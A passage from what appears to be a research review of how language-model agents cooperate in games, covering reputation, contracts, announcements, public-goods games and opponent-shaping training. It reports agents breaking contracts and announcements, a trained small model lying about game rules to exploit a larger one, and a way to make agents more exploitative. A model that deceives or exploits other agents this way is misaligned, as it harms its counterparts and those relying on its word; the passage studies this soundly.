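Reputation did worst, although in theory it can support full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, the opposite of requiring newcomers to earn cooperation. Adding information about a partner's earlier partners lowered the score further, although in theory a player needs it to judge a defection fairly. Shorter histories worked better. The researchers suspect that models handle long records badly. *The Memory Curse* (2026) examines this directly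 by varying the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds for seven models, and concludes that expanded recall erodes cooperative intent.

The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or because their training data discussed it so much. Their cooperation in less familiar situations may therefore be worse than the averages suggest.

### When nothing enforces the promise

CoopEval's contracts take effect automatically, but a party to an ordinary contract can break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary English and then carry it out over several weeks, during which prices changed and some goods spoiled or went missing. For comparison, the paper also calculated how several ideal players would behave. One of them, the conditional complier, keeps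 the contract until it sees the other side break it, and from then on assumes it faces an exploiter. This is close to grim trigger, with the contract defining what counts as a defection.

The language-model agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, and did so even when the contract was easy to keep. Direct instructions or institutional incentives against breaking contracts reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents then earned considerably less. These rates measure how often the agents exploit others, but they also imply that an agent that simply trusts a signed contract will often lose.

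Announcements are weaker than contracts, and models differ in how they interpret them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its actual move. The same model could be honest in one game and not in another. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the smallest effort anyone makes, but it broke 61.9 per cent of them in a game where one player has to give up some reward or everybody loses.

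An agent can break its announcement without hurting anyone. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Five Llama 4 Maverick agents kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each. Five GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they did so by ordering the expensive dish, and earned 2 each.

The harm came in groups that mixed models. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk, so some agents earned more than others from the first round on, and ten rounds of experience didn't close the gap. A model that cooperates well with its own copies can still be outscored when it meets another company's model.

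### Cooperating out of habit

A cooperative agent needs to notice when cooperating no longer achieves anything. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, everybody keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. The fair share is 20 units each.

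Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributions benefited no one. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced these contributions for most of them, but made little difference to Grok 4.20.

Then the researchers seated one model with five scripted players who never contributed. The pool can't reach 120 in that case, so the model's best choice is to keep everything, which guarantees it an average of 40(1 − *p*). The models contributed these amounts:

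| Model | While the target was still possible | After it had become impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

The first column partly reflects what every cooperator loses while finding out what the others are like. No belief about the other players can justify the losses in the second. At a risk of 50 per cent, an agent that gave away as much as Grok did would keep an average of about 4.7 units out of the 20 it could have guaranteed itself. Grok also did badly in groups with other models, each of which earned more than it did. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when the other five players were all Grok, and left them to cover the rest.

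In this game, a single agent can exploit a group by contributing nothing in the last round. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when a copy of Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 survived the same replacement because they contributed slightly more than they needed to.

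The habit of cooperating may also be easy to remove. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a mechanism inside the models that keeps them from playing the Nash equilibrium, and shows that adjusting it makes an agent more exploitative. In the paper's mixed groups, one agent that played the equilibrium was enough to make cooperation collapse.

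### What ordinary training does

The obvious way to train agents to do better in dealings with other agents is to have them play many games and reinforce whatever earns them the most. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using several families of open models, each playing against itself. Every one ended up greedy in all three games tested. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models began with some cooperation and lost it during training.

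In Trust-and-Split, the most demanding of the three games, two agents divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values a coin at 10 and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, then both propose how many coins they should get. If the proposals add up to more than ten, each agent gets coins in proportion to its proposal. The agents see both hands and proposals before the next round.

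If both agents always tell the truth and leave all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 a round. An agent that always asks for all ten coins gets at least five, whatever the other does. Five coins are worth 50 to it in half of the rounds and 5 in the other half, so its security value is 27.5. Agents that Piche and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 27.5 with their own copies, because they were honest about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

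Piche and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. Sometimes it lied about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get most of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

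This is the most worrying result for released models, because the exploiter needed only practice, with no special knowledge of its target. Anyone who can play against a deployed agent many times could try the same thing. It is less clear how far the result generalises to models that reason for longer, because they might check the claim about scissors.

### Shaping how the other agent learns

Two agents trained in the ordinary way usually drift into defection because each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. Learning-aware agents have also extorted naive learners of this kind. Opponent-shaping methods instead account for how the other agent will learn. The first, LOLA (2018), looks for changes that would raise an agent's reward against the strategy its opponent will have after the opponent's next learning step. This lets it learn tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.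 Model-free opponent shaping, introduced in 2022, doesn't need an explicit model of how the opponent learns (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues used a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, which some of the same researchers had earlier developed for small neural networks. The "advantage" of a move is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to its advantage. Let *A* stand for Alice's advantages, *B* for Bob's, and γ for the discount factor. Advantage Alignment reinforces Alice's move in round *t* in proportion to

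*A*ₜ + β γ *B*ₜ × (sum over earlier rounds *k* of γᵗ⁻ᵏ *A*ₖ),

where β sets how much the second term counts. The sum in brackets measures how well Alice has been doing lately. If it is positive, training favours moves that help Bob. If it is negative, training favours moves that hurt him.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now would lower Alice's payoff by 1 and raise Bob's by 3. If Bob was generous in the previous round and Alice got 2 more than usual, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.86, and training makes her more likely to cooperate in that situation. If he exploited her and she got 2 less than usual, the total is −5.86, and training makes her less likely to cooperate. She learns to reciprocate without being told which moves count as cooperating. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for larger groups, with one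 such term for each other player.

The formula requires Bob's advantages, which are available only when the same people train both agents. After training, the agent sees only what any player would see.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B in this way eight times, with different random seeds, and had it play against earlier versions of itself to vary its opponents. These are the scores in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators are agents trained to maximise both players' total reward, and the defectors are agents trained in the ordinary way.

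| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with its copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with a cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with a defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator with its copy | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator with a defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |

Against defectors, the trained agent's security loss is 1.3 points a round, compared with 10 for the cooperator, and it finishes 3.8 points behind. Much of the security loss probably comes from cooperating before it knows whom it faces, as the first-round loss did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a copy of itself, it gains 14.1 of a possible 22.5 points over its security value. This compares well with ARCTIC, which lost much less against a defector but also gained much less with a copy.

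The agent also exploits others. A cooperator who plays with it scores well above 27.5 but 7.8 points less than the agent. In a second game, where the agents divide several kinds of items and can't send messages, it scored 134 while a cooperator scored 102.7. Advantage Alignment trains an agent to maximize its own reward, so, like Manipulator, the agent has no incentive to avoid exploiting a partner who never retaliates.

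Two of the eight runs became greedy. If both scored 27.5 with copies of themselves in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, which would produce roughly the spread between runs that Piche and colleagues report. A designer can detect a greedy agent by testing it before release, so this adds more to the training needed than to the risk of using the result. A more serious problem is that the method may depend on the model. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 7B with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model's output became malformed.

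The researchers kept the finished agent fixed and trained new opponents against it to see whether the opponents would learn to exploit it, as happened with GPT-OSS-120B. They instead learned to cooperate, because nothing else they tried earned more.

### Training against varied opponents

Similar behaviour may be possible without a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks in Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each network played half of its matches against another learning network and half against a randomly chosen strategy with a memory of one round, without being told which kind of opponent it had. Two learning algorithms, one of them standard, both led to cooperation.

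The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time. Networks that trained only against each other ended up defecting. So did networks that received information about who the opponent was, even though more accurate information usually helps a conditional cooperator. An agent that meets many unknown strategies has to work out from the history what it is facing and adapt during the match, without any change to its network. The networks that defected did not have to learn this. Weis and colleagues showed that an agent that adapts this way can be extorted. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned to take the larger share, much as Press and Dyson's strategies do. When two such extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more, and both ended up cooperating.

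Meulemans and colleagues found the same process with separate naive and learning-aware agents, but here every network plays both parts. This is encouraging because language models already adapt to what they read and train on varied material. But the networks were small and played only the Prisoner's Dilemma. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary training made language models greedy, but those models played only against themselves, so nobody yet knows whether varied opponents would have prevented it.

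Reciprocators, which Zhou, Hong and Kao introduced in 2024, receive an extra reward for returning help and harm in kind, so they need no model of how the other agent learns. The designer has to decide in advance that reciprocity is worthwhile, whereas the networks in the mixed pool learn this themselves.

### An opponent who only wants to do harm

The opponents in these training experiments were mostly trying to earn as much as they could. The experiments can therefore show whether exploiting an agent is profitable, but not how much damage an opponent willing to earn less could do to it.

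Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they have no worst-case guarantee, and say that one is not straightforward to define when the players' interests only partly conflict. For a single agent's own losses, though, the security value provides a definition. In Trust-and-Split, that value is 27.5 a round, and a researcher could train an opponent whose only reward is to push the agent below it. A similar test would be useful for the networks that Weis and colleagues trained. Because the networks' ability to adapt made the earlier version open to extortion, the opponent should instead try to take most of the joint gain while leaving them above their security value.
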